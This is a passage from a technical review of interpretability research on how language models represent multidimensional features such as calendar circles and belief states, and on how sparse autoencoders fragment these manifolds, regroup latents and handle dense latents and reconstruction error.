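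For networks with a ReLU, the evidence comes from experiments. A network trained on 12 synthetic features correlated in a cycle arranged them in a circle if it had fewer than six dimensions, in opposite pairs if it had six to ten, and at right angles if it had twelve. On Wikipedia text, a network with 1,000 dimensions for its 10,000 words put the months in a circle. The vector for "Christmas" pointed towards December, so "December" helped to reconstruct it, while the contributions of all twelve months together nearly cancelled. The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" alone, but related words in real passages helped raise its R² for that word above 0.5. The ReLU still suppressed false positives when those related words appeared without "Beatles".

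In this setting, correlations explain the ordered circles and clusters of related words. Apollo Research had anticipated this answer and doubted that a large correlation matrix would count as an explanation. Symmetry removes some of that doubt because it lets fewer numbers describe the matrix. A 12-by-12 symmetric matrix has 78 separate entries, but seven numbers determine it if it is also circulant. However, the autoencoder receives words as ready-made features and only has to copy them. Nobody has shown that correlations account for the whole arrangement of SAE directions in a language model.

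Some shapes appear even without correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the relative position of pairs of US cities (Seattle is north-west of Denver), with no city paired more often with its neighbours. The network still learned a map, and a linear probe located held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the two map coordinates in the city embeddings lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing only those two lowered it to 22%, which indicates that the map exists because the network computes with it. They call such coordinates value-coding features, and use the term presence-coding features for those that mark whether something is there. Checking whether a shape follows the co-occurrences in the data helps to distinguish the two, but a language model's calendar circles could come from both co-occurrence and computation, since the model also uses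 them for arithmetic.

### Distance along a manifold

If similarity falls with calendar distance, it may be possible to measure distances between concepts from the activations. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, work out conditions for this. They treat a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as dates and the number of days separating them. They assume that each value has its own direction, which changes continuously with the value. They also assume that, for two nearby values at distance *d*, cosine similarity is a smooth, decreasing function of the squared distance:

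cosine similarity = g(*d*²), with g′(0) < 0

Two unit vectors with cosine similarity *c* are √(2 − 2*c*) apart. Here *c* = g(*d*²), which is about 1 + g′(0)*d*² for small *d*, so the distance between the vectors is about √(−2g′(0)) × *d*. Adding up many small steps gives the paper's theorem that the length of a path along the manifold is a constant times the length of the corresponding path through the values. The straight-line distance between two distant points on the manifold need not be proportional to the distance between their values, because the manifold may bend between them.

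To test this, the team estimated path lengths by stepping between neighbouring points. For dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, the estimates correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between them. The match for colours was weaker. In GPT-2 small, the years 1900 to 1999 lay in almost perfect order, but recent years were further apart than early ones. The correlation reached 0.99 when the team measured distance on the scale log(2019 − year), which counts back from GPT-2's release. They tried this scale after the ordinary one had failed, so the fit needs to be confirmed on other models.

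They also had to reduce the text embeddings to a few principal components before the distances matched. The exponential fall-off in co-occurrence may explain why. It is too steep near zero to satisfy the smoothness assumption. The gap between neighbours would shrink with √*d* instead of *d*, so a curve through ever finer values would become infinitely long. Keeping only the slowest waves removes this problem, so the two theories are compatible for the broad shape of a manifold but not for its finest detail.

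Manifolds may bend through more dimensions than they seem to require because of what later layers compute from them. A linear map can recover a value *z* from an arc in a plane, but it can recover *z*² or *z*³ as well only if the curve extends into more dimensions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which examines how a model counts the characters in a line of text, similarly explains ripples in the manifold as a way to keep different counts distinguishable while using few dimensions.

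### Belief states

Co-occurrence describes which words go together, but predicting the next token can also depend on hidden circumstances that change as the text goes on. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied this with hidden Markov models, processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. An ideal predictor keeps a probability for each hidden state. This list of probabilities, η, is its belief state, and each new token x changes it to

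η′ = ηTₓ / (sum of the entries of ηTₓ)

where Tₓ holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while emitting x.

One simple process emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Before any digits are observed, each of the three steps is equally likely to come next. If the first digit observed is a 1, the random digit comes next with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the second is also a 1, the fixed 0 must come next. Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. With more than three states, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional simplex.

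For another three-state process, called Mess3, the ideal belief states form a fractal inside the triangle. The team trained a small transformer on the process's output, then used linear regression to map its 64-dimensional residual stream activations to the belief states. The projected activations reproduced the fractal, even when the regression was fitted on 20% of the inputs and tested on the rest. When the team shuffled the pairing of inputs and belief states, the projected activations collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

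A third process has different belief states that predict the same next token. Distances between the transformer's representations of these states matched distances between the belief states (R² of 0.95) far better than distances between next-token predictions (R² of 0.31). The team had to combine all layers to find these representations. In theory, retaining this information is useful because it can matter for later tokens, but it does not have to be arranged linearly. A transformer built by hand solves the same task without a linear arrangement. The regression also does not show that the network updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

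Natural language has so many hidden states that a single simplex would not fit in the residual stream. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers instead use a separate subspace for each process, using data from five parallel processes with three latent dimensions each. A joint belief state varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate ones need only 5 × 2 = 10. The team proved that separate subspaces lose no information if the processes remain independent once the token is known. A trained transformer needed 11 dimensions for 95% of the variance in its activations, against 135 for the joint arrangement, and its five subspaces were nearly orthogonal. Even when random noise in the tokens made the separate arrangement lossy, activations first shrank to about ten dimensions and expanded only later in training.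 These results suggest why activations might be sums of components in small subspaces, but the evidence so far comes only from small networks trained on synthetic data.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls it an open question whether similar simplices form for the hidden variables of ordinary language, such as syntactic role. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tested an intermediate case. Gemma 2 2B wrote ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated SAE directions. At each token, the active direction had a 5% chance of switching to one of its two neighbours on an invented ring. A new 110-million-parameter model, trained only on this text, tracked the probabilities of the eight states with an R² of 0.49. A linear probe identified the current state 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal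 observer.

The average activations for the eight states formed a ring, but this could have been an artefact. Just after a switch, activations may still carry traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour, and this would pull neighbouring averages together. When Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first switch, the ring disappeared from the top two principal components, but a direct search still found a plane in which the states lay in a circle. This plane explained 38% of the variance between the averages, and the true order of the states fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In two control models, one trained on unsteered text and the other on text where the state could jump anywhere, the true order ranked near the middle. The order in which hidden states follow one another can therefore be enough to arrange unrelated concepts in a ring, though the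 ring was only a minor part of this model's geometry.

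## What sparse autoencoders do with a multidimensional feature

A sparse autoencoder builds every reconstruction from single directions, so it must combine several latents to represent a ring or a plane. The number it needs depends mainly on how many latents are allowed to be active at once.

### Covering a circle with single directions

If a feature's values lie on a circle of radius 1 and only one latent can be active per input, the best reconstruction of a point is its projection onto that latent's decoder direction, and the error is the sine of the angle between them. Keeping the error to at most 0.1 requires an angle of at most 5.7°. SAE latents are never negative, so each covers an arc of about 11.5° centered on its decoder direction, and the circle needs 32 latents. If latents could also be negative, each would cover the opposite arc as well, and 16 would be enough. For an error of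 at most 0.01, the numbers rise to 315 and 158.

A sparse autoencoder can reproduce every point on the circle exactly if two latents can be active at once. Two latents with directions at right angles are enough if latents can be negative. Three nonnegative latents with directions 120° apart also work, because every point on the circle lies between two of them.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version. Suppose a feature occupies *d* dimensions, its values lie at distance *t* from the origin, and at most *k* latents can be active for it, with *k* smaller than *d*. To keep every error below ε, the dictionary needs at least

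C(*t*/ε)^((*d* − *k*)/*k*)

decoder directions, where C does not depend on ε. For a circle with one active latent the exponent is 1, so halving the error doubles the number. For a six-dimensional feature, halving the error raises the bound 32-fold with one active latent, fourfold with two and twofold with three. Once six can be active, six directions at right angles are enough for any error (again allowing negative values).

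The bound applies only to features whose values include every direction within some small patch of their subspace. A curve that winds through six dimensions fails this condition, and the number of lines needed to cover it grows only in proportion to 1/ε. The bound also depends on allowing only a few active latents. SAEs for language models often keep dozens of latents active on each token, so geometry alone does not stop them from using two to represent a weekday.

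However, other features compete for those places. Dalili and Mahdavi trained TopK SAEs on synthetic activations with known subspaces and counted the latents that made up 90% of a feature's reconstruction. For 16-dimensional features, the count rose from 32 to 647 when they cut the budget from 64 active latents to 32. For four-dimensional features, the count was about 8 with either budget. The counts of 32 and 8 are twice the dimension, as expected if each axis had one latent for its positive end and another for its negative end.

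### Why an L1 penalty rewards extra directions

An L1 penalty can favor splitting a feature even when the SAE's budget isn't tight. Dalili and Mahdavi define the loss as half the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the latents' sizes, and they assume a perfect encoder that gives every input the best possible latent values. For example, in a two-dimensional feature, an input of length 1 at 45° to both axes has coordinates (0.707, 0.707). If the dictionary contains only the two axes and λ = 0.2, the penalty shrinks each latent by 0.2, to 0.507.

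| Decoder directions | Latent values | Reconstruction term | L1 term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two axes | 0.507, 0.507 | 0.040 | 0.203 | 0.243 |
| Two axes and the diagonal | 0, 0, 0.8 | 0.020 | 0.160 | 0.180 |

The two axes already span the plane, so adding the diagonal does not let the dictionary express anything new. It lowers the loss because the L1 penalty increases with the total distance travelled along the available directions, and the diagonal of a square is shorter than two of its sides combined.

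The same holds in any number of dimensions above one, for any extra off-axis direction inside the subspace, provided the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and λ is less than *t*/√*d*. When every axis latent is active, shrinkage leaves an unexplained remainder with a component of size λ along each axis. A new unit direction with coordinates c has a dot product of λ‖c‖₁ with this remainder if their signs match, and ‖c‖₁ exceeds 1 for any direction that is not an axis. Switching the new latent on slightly therefore reduces the reconstruction term by more than it adds to the penalty. Dalili and Mahdavi also show that a dictionary with spare copies of the axes is not at a local minimum, because turning a copy slightly away from the original lowers the average loss. Training therefore favors spreading the copies apart.

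The incentive to add directions is modest. Averaged over the whole circle, the loss in this example is about 0.216 with two axes and cannot fall below 0.18 however many directions are added. Engels and colleagues saw the effect in a small experiment in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, where they trained SAEs with an L1-style penalty on points from a single circle. An SAE with two latents used both on every point, and its constant offset shifted the circle so that positive values could reach all of it. An SAE with ten latents spread them around the circle and used only some of them at each point. Rotating all ten directions together would not change the loss, so no choice of ten was more natural than another.

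The proof does not cover TopK SAEs, which do not penalize the size of a latent's activation. Two axes would work as well as any other solution if a TopK SAE could spare two active latents for the feature. It can still gain by covering a point with one latent and using the other for a different feature. This would explain the jump from 32 latents to 647, but nobody has proved that training a TopK SAE must split the feature into fragments.

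### Compact capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which latents can represent a manifold.

| | Latents active at one point | Latents for the whole manifold | Relation between latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | The same small set everywhere | About the embedding dimension | Active together |
| Shattering | One or a few, different in each region | Many more | Rarely active together |
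| Dilution | Several, partly shared with nearby regions | Many more | Some active together, others not |

In shattering, the latents resemble hippocampal place cells, each of which fires when an animal is in one part of its surroundings. Dilution is harder to interpret because a latent neither covers its own region nor acts as a coordinate for the whole shape.

Compact capture is possible in principle. Bhalla and colleagues prove a subspace recovery theorem for a manifold that lies in a *k*-dimensional subspace, after a constant shift. It assumes that *k* of the decoder directions span exactly that subspace, that the SAE reconstructs the manifold to within a small error, and that no two decoder directions in the dictionary have a dot product larger in size than μ, where

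μ < 1/(2*k* − 1)

Those *k* latents alone then reconstruct the manifold, with an error in proportion to the SAE's own.

These conditions are strict. For a circle, μ must be below 1/3, but any three directions in a plane include a pair whose dot product is at least 0.5 in absolute value. The theorem therefore stops applying once the dictionary has a third latent in the circle's plane, and an L1 penalty rewards adding one. Dalili and Mahdavi found clusters of latents linked by cosine similarities of 0.5 or more in an SAE for Mistral 7B, so that dictionary breaks the condition too. The theorem also replaces the trained encoder with an idealised procedure that picks directions one at a time and refits their coefficients after each choice. It shows that a good dictionary can capture a manifold compactly, but does not show that training finds such a dictionary or that a real encoder would use it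 properly.

To see what training does, the team built data from 48 known manifolds: six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They placed each manifold at random in a 128-dimensional space and summed points from four manifolds, plus a little noise, to make each data point. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active. To measure how well an SAE captured a manifold, they chose the few decoder directions that explain most of the manifold's variance and computed the R² of the reconstruction from those latents alone, using the values the SAE gave them. Capture is compact when R² is near 1 with as many latents as the manifold has embedding dimensions.

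The SAEs passed through all three regimes as the number of active latents, *k*, grew. With very few, they shattered the manifolds. With an intermediate number, small groups of latents spanned each manifold's subspace. With more, redundant latents also became active, and capture gave way to dilution. The paper reports the best capture score near *k* = 4, but the groups of latents matched the true manifolds most cleanly at *k* of about 8 to 16. The latter range makes more sense, because four of these manifolds need 10.5 coordinates on average. Compact capture depended on a *k* that suited the data, but nobody knows the right *k* for a language model in advance, and it probably varies from token to token.

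The team trained five types of SAE on real activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1-8B: L1, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. They used dictionaries of 32,768 and 65,536 latents and 500 million tokens of text, and kept the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. The test manifolds included colours, temperatures, days and years. The variance explained kept rising as the number of latents allowed per manifold went well past the embedding dimension, and then levelled off. They conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds. The main curve averages over manifolds and SAE types, so it doesn't show whether any one type comes closer to compact capture. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) also concludes that ordinary SAEs break manifolds into fragments.

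A plot of each latent's activation against position on the manifold is what neuroscientists call a tuning curve. On the manifold of years, these curves were smooth, limited in range and overlapping. Most of the SAEs had some latents for the last digit, which were active once every ten years, and others for the decade, so a year such as 1987 could be identified only from a combination of latents. The tokeniser may explain part of this pattern. Llama 3.1 splits a four-digit year after the third digit, so the activation studied is the one at the last digit, and a latent that simply detects "7" would peak every ten years. On the weekday manifold, different latents dominated near different days, and the boundaries between their regions varied with the type of SAE.

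### A rhyme spread over 23 latents

An example from Goodfire shows how fragmentation affects the labels researchers rely on. The company found a subspace in a language model's activations that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from perfect rhymes such as "door", through near-rhymes such as "car", to poor ones such as "wire". An SAE reconstructs this manifold with 23 latents, each labeled by another language model that saw examples of what activates it.

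None of the 23 labels refers to rhyme or sound. One latent is for tokens starting with "Mor", such as Morris and Morocco, another for the word "correlation", and a third for the token "Horde" in games and fantasy. Others are for right triangles, closing HTML tags, human evolution and the parties named in legal opinions. Seventeen of the labels concern words or fragments that contain the letters "or", so someone who saw all 23 together might suspect a connection with spelling. But the labels don't suggest an ordering in which "car" comes before "wire", and in practice people read latents one at a time from a list of tens of thousands.

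The labels may be partly at fault, because descriptions based on a few strongly activating examples tend to be narrow. Goodfire also reports no intervention on this manifold, so it is unclear whether the model uses the ordering when it writes verse. The problem is milder for temperature. In Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the temperature manifold, and one about extreme heat is active at the other. Both labels are accurate, but they don't show that the latents belong to a single scale.

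Bhalla and colleagues argue that fragmentation also explains some older complaints about SAEs. Two SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different latents, which is unsurprising if the activations lie on a manifold, because it can be tiled in many equally good ways. Steering with a single latent often works badly, possibly because it pushes the activation off the manifold. For example, if Monday and Tuesday are unit vectors 51° apart on a circle, adding Tuesday's direction to a Monday activation gives a point halfway between the two days in angle but 1.8 times as far from the centre as either. These explanations are plausible, but the team did not test how much of either problem they account for.

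### How much of a dictionary manifolds could absorb

Fragments make a feature harder to read, and they may also use up latents that could have represented something else. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat the dictionary as a fixed stock of N latents to divide among features. If feature i occurs with frequency pᵢ and receives nᵢ latents, the total loss is

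Σ pᵢL(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N

where L(n) is the loss on a feature that has n latents. A feature that is simply present or absent needs one latent, and more do not help. If all features were like this, an SAE with N latents would learn the N most frequent ones. But if L keeps falling as latents tile a manifold, the best use of the next latent may be another tile on a common manifold rather than a first latent for a rare concept.

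Michaud and colleagues assume that frequencies fall as *i*^−(1+α) and that the loss on each feature falls as *n*^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features that the SAE finds grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, increasing the number of latents tenfold would increase the number of features found only fivefold. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, with a small β, and every other feature needed one latent, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features. The model assumes that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy orthogonal subspaces. Neither assumption is quite true of real SAEs.

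Whether this happens in practice depends on how quickly L levels off. The team trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on single synthetic manifolds. On a circle, adding latents could keep reducing the loss until there were dozens of them. On some higher-dimensional spheres, the loss could keep falling up to at least 10,000 latents, with β around 0.05 for spheres of six to eight dimensions. Every point on these manifolds was at the same distance from the centre. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about 2*d* latents, the same two per dimension that Dalili and Mahdavi's TopK SAEs used when their budget was large enough. JumpReLU SAEs behaved similarly. Varying distance is probably the more realistic case, since the weekday circle in GPT-2 is closer to a cone.

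This result seems to conflict with the L1 proof, in which extra directions still lower the loss at every sufficiently large radius. The encoder may explain the difference, because the proof gives each input its best possible latent values, whereas a ReLU latent compares a dot product with a fixed threshold. A threshold of 0.9 selects points within 26° of the latent's direction at distance 1, within 63° at distance 2, and none at distance 0.5. Narrow tiles would therefore work at one distance and fail at others. TopK compares latents with one another, and scaling an activation up need not change their order, so TopK SAEs may be less protected against tiling. Michaud and colleagues did not test TopK SAEs.

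Evidence from trained SAEs is inconclusive. The team plotted how often latents were active in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, ordering them from most to least frequent. The slopes on a logarithmic plot were −0.74 and −0.57. The team took these to suggest an α of 0.5 to 0.7, but under the paper's formula any positive α gives a slope steeper than −1, so the estimate is hard to use. The frequencies of latents also may not match the frequencies of features, especially if latents are fragments of features.

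The spacing of decoder directions is further evidence on whether SAEs tile manifolds, because thousands of latents on one low-dimensional manifold would have to lie close together. In Gemma Scope, few latents had a near-identical neighbour. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97, and in the SAE that the team examined closely, each such neighbour was never active in over 250 million tokens. Many of the latents that did activate in these pairs responded to single digits or letters, which may mean that training had begun to tile a manifold there and then stopped. SAEs trained on Inception-v1, an image classifier, had many more near-identical pairs, though these could be duplicates.

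Dalili and Mahdavi's clusters also suggest moderate redundancy. The median ratio of a cluster's size to the number of principal components needed for 80% of its variance was 1.67 in Mistral 7B and 2.18 in GPT-2. Michaud and colleagues leave the question open. This evidence suggests that dilution reduces the legibility of current SAEs more than their capacity, although a few very common manifolds could take a large share of the latents without affecting the median ratio.

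### Regrouping latents after training

If the dictionary contains all the pieces of a manifold, it may be possible to find and reassemble them. Engels and colleagues found the calendar circles by grouping latents with similar decoder directions. They reasoned that a sparsity penalty discourages an SAE from using two latents at once for a circle, so a large SAE should fill the circle's plane with many latents at small angles to one another. In a test with two synthetic circles in separate planes, the method recovered both almost exactly.

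The team divided about 25,000 SAE latents for GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly half of the clusters by eye. Their Mistral 7B SAE had 65,536 latents, too many for the same algorithm, so they linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected set as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters, of which they inspected about 2,000. The weekday cluster had a group of points for "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and the month cluster placed "winter" between December and January. Apart from days and months, they found nothing in Mistral that was clearly both interesting and irreducible.

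Cosine similarity is an unreliable guide to which latents belong to the same feature. Four latents at the ends of two perpendicular axes can reconstruct a circle perfectly, but no two of them have a cosine similarity above zero, so a threshold of 0.5 would put them in four separate clusters. Clustering by cosine similarity works best when latents densely tile a manifold, because a chain of close neighbours then joins one side to the other. The resulting clusters carry some information about how a model divides its activation space. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) built subspaces from such clusters, and these subspaces scored significantly better on its tests than the other baselines.

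Bhalla and colleagues group latents by when they are active instead. They reduce each latent to a state sᵢ, which is 1 if it is active and −1 if it is not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of latents and the second over single latents. The field hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how latents i and j affect each other's odds of being active when all other latents are held fixed. If Jᵢⱼ is 0.5, switching latent j on multiplies the odds that latent i is active by e², or about 7.4. If Jᵢⱼ is −0.5, it divides the odds by the same factor.

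Unlike a plain correlation, a coupling measures how two latents are related when the others are held fixed. If latents for "ski" and "frost" are often active together only because both accompany a latent for winter, they are correlated but their coupling is zero. A latent that is active almost everywhere gets a large field and weak couplings, so it does not connect unrelated groups.

Latents that capture a manifold compactly have positive couplings because they are active together, while latents that shatter it have negative ones. The procedure therefore looks for communities of latents with strong couplings of either sign. It then runs PCA on each community's latent values and keeps the communities whose values vary mainly along a few components. In the synthetic test, the procedure recovered the shapes of all eight types of manifold without labels, even from SAEs that had not captured them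 compactly.

On Llama 3.1-8B, the team compared five measures of similarity on nine latents, the top three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one latent is active given that another is) separated the three sets most clearly. Ordinary correlation and cosine similarity between decoder directions did not separate them. The test was small, and conditional co-activation, which is much simpler, did about as well as the Ising model, so the evidence for preferring the Ising model comes mostly from the synthetic data.

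The full procedure, applied to a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents, found separate communities for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a manifold that the team had not been looking for, which arranges scientific text by how much measurement error and imprecision it describes. Unsupervised methods are most useful for finding features like this, because nobody would have thought to write sentence templates for them. The manifold is still only a candidate, because no published intervention has shown that moving an activation along it changes how confidently the model writes.

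Dilution makes regrouping unreliable because a diluted manifold has both positive and negative couplings, which leave the community without a clear signature. Many latents also have mixed selectivity (they respond to parts of several manifolds), so a method that assigns each latent to only one community will misplace them for some of their uses. Regrouping is even less accurate when concepts tend to occur together. Size is another obstacle, since a dictionary of 32,768 latents has 537 million pairs. Bhalla and colleagues describe the procedure as a workaround until better tools exist.

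### What the fragments preserve

SAEs may still preserve the geometry. Goodfire says that they fragment manifolds more than they lose them, and Bhalla and colleagues argue that an SAE with low reconstruction error must preserve the shape, because the reconstructed points lie close to the originals. That argument is sound for manifolds that account for much of the variance. It is weaker for those that account for little, since an SAE that explains 85% of the variance could omit one entirely.

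When Bhalla and colleagues matched latents across different SAEs, the latents' decoder directions agreed poorly, as did their activations on random text, but their activations on inputs from a single manifold agreed well. The SAEs had divided the manifold into different latents that together gave similar coordinates for it. Interventions on Mistral also succeeded using a weekday plane built from SAE latents, which would have been impossible if the SAE had destroyed the circle.

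SAEs also work without a list of concepts, and at a scale that manual analysis cannot match. When they became popular, most of the alternatives in use needed labelled examples of each concept. Goodfire still considers SAEs useful for breaking down activations, provided people remember their limits, and it starts its own search for manifolds from SAE latents. But it does not consider regrouping the most efficient approach and is developing architectures designed to find manifolds during training. Dalili and Mahdavi's SASA is another attempt to avoid creating the fragments. It replaces each latent's single direction with a small subspace.

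## Features that are active on most inputs

Some information matters at almost every token. For example, a model has to track the length of the current sentence to predict a full stop. In contrast, a model may need a two-dimensional subspace to represent the day of the week, but this feature is usually inactive because most text does not mention weekdays.

### Why sparsity penalties discourage them

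A latent's L1 penalty is proportional to its average value, so the penalty for a latent with a value of 1 on every token is a thousand times that for one that reaches 1 on only one token in a thousand. An SAE may still learn a latent that is always active, because leaving out a strong, constant signal raises the reconstruction error on every token. Such latents are hard to name because they are active on tokens of every kind. Some researchers have added further penalties to get rid of them.

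The L1 penalty can also lead an SAE to split one dense signal between two latents that point in opposite directions. Suppose a signal varies evenly between −1 and 1. One nonnegative latent can represent it if the SAE's constant offset moves the zero point to −1, but the latent's average value is then 1. If one latent represents the positive values and another the negative, their averages add up to only 0.5, so the pair reconstructs the signal equally well with half the L1 penalty. Using data that vary along a single line, Dorrell (2026) shows in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that such pairs follow from the dictionary-learning objective. The split is then a product of the SAE, even if the direction is real. It also makes the signal look less dense than it is, because each latent is active only about half the time.

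Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found these pairs throughout the SAEs they examined in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. To find a latent's opposite, they compared it with every other latent, multiplied the cosine similarity of the two encoder directions by that of the two decoder directions, and kept the largest product. Exact opposites score 1 because both similarities are −1. Duplicates would also score 1, but they found none. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. This pattern held in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, for both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. Neither type of SAE penalises the size of a latent's activation, so the L1 saving cannot fully explain the pairs.

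### Removing the dense subspace

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents are a by-product of SAE training. They trained a TopK SAE on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. If training created dense latents, they should have reappeared, but the new SAE learned almost none. When the researchers instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse latents, many dense latents still appeared. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

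This is good evidence that the density comes from the activations, but it doesn't show that every dense latent is a meaningful feature. A dense latent could also be a mixture of many sparse features, and removing the subspace would remove the mixture too. The team suspects that some dense latents are mixtures. The control is also imperfect because it matched the number of latents but not the variance they explain, which is probably much higher for dense latents.

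Even where the signals are real, individual latents may not correspond to them. If signals *a* and *b* are both present on every token, latents for *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* can reconstruct them just as well. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the dense subspace than for any single direction in it.

### What dense latents track

The team used automatic tests to sort the dense latents in Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

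| Kind | Test | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Correlation above 0.4 in size with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text | Sentence and paragraph position before layer 10, position in the text throughout |
| Parts of speech | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts activity with an AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Early layers |
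| Context | More than 75% of the changes caused by steering go in the intended direction | Middle layers |
| Next letter | At least 90 of the 100 tokens that the latent most promotes, or most suppresses, share a first letter | Last layer |
| Entropy | More than 0.2 of the encoder's length lies in the ten directions with the least direct effect on the output | Last layers |

The position latents are the easiest to accept. The paragraph latents did not respond to line breaks that the team inserted only as formatting, so they seem to track real paragraph boundaries.

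The meaning of the context latents changes from text to text. In one article, an opposed pair at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the casino's search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. The team steered Gemma towards each side of such pairs and asked a second language model, the judge, which side's earlier passages the continuation resembled. For one pair at layer 13, 81.5% of the changed verdicts went in the intended direction. For the best pairs, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the comparison passages came from the same text, but 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. These directions may work like registers that mark the current topic. Most of these results would also fit if the directions represented an abstract property that nobody has managed to describe.

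At the last layer, 114 latents each promote or suppress tokens that start with the same letter, and 21 of these latents are dense. The one for R is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. These latents relate to the next token, not the current one.

The entropy latents lie in directions that barely change the score of any output token. They can still affect the prediction, because Gemma divides the final activation by its size before computing the scores. Extra length in one of these directions shrinks the activation's components in all other directions. If the activation becomes √2 times as long, a gap of 3 between two tokens' scores falls to 2.1, and the odds between them fall from 20 to 1 to about 8 to 1. The prediction becomes less certain, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same. When Sun and colleagues removed one such pair, the entropy of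 the output (how widely it spreads probability over tokens) fell. The effect was much smaller when they held the divisor fixed, as expected if the latents act mainly through the divisor.

Latents in these low-effect directions make up 40% of the dense latents at the last layer, but removing some of them hardly changed the entropy. For those, the category describes where the latents lie but not what they do. One opposed pair usually follows the first principal component of the activations, and its meaning is also generally unclear. Across all layers, the team explained fewer than half of the dense latents.

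### Structure in the reconstruction error

SAE latents may fail to capture some dense information. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the reconstruction error x − x̂ in SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map from the activation to the error on 150,000 tokens and tested it on 97,000 others. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. A linear probe explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length.

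An SAE that ignored one subspace and reproduced everything else perfectly would have an error of VVᵀx, which is an exact linear function of x. Predictable error is therefore a sign that the SAE is leaving out particular parts of the space. The team models the error as a sum of three terms:

error = features not yet learned + dense component + mistakes made by the SAE

Features that the SAE has not learned should be largely predictable if they are nearly orthogonal to those it has learned. A dense component with its own subspace should also be predictable. Encoder mistakes, such as activating the wrong latent, are not linear in x.

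The terms should also behave differently as the dictionary grows. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, with the number of active latents held fixed, the predictable part of the error shrank in larger SAEs while the unpredictable part stayed about constant, as expected if larger dictionaries capture rarer features but keep making the same mistakes. The fitted curve for the total error levelled off above the constant part. Extending that curve well beyond existing SAEs suggests that some predictable error would remain even in a huge one, and a dense component is a natural candidate for that remainder. In some other layers, the unpredictable part also fell somewhat with size.

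The unpredictable part seems to contain fewer ordinary features. A new SAE trained on it left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for one trained on the predictable part, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on an automatic test of interpretability. But if the unpredictable part consists of encoder mistakes, a better encoder should reduce it. Keeping the decoder and replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best latents lowered the total error by 3% to 5% but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged. Fragmented manifolds could contribute, since the error of a tiled circle is nonlinear, but that error should fall as the tiles become narrower. Researchers still don't know what the constant part consists of.

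Engels and colleagues suggest giving SAEs a small dense channel alongside the sparse latents. A later method adds a dense channel that uses the preceding text.

### Separating context from new information

An SAE's training loss is a sum of separate terms, one per token. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, read this sum as a statement about probability. Minimising λ‖z‖₁ on each token amounts to assuming that the codes z₁ to z_T for a text of T tokens have probability

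P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λ‖z₁‖₁) × … × exp(−λ‖z_T‖₁)

A product of this kind means that the code for one token carries no information about the code for the next, and that the expected number of active latents is the same at the start of a text as at the end.

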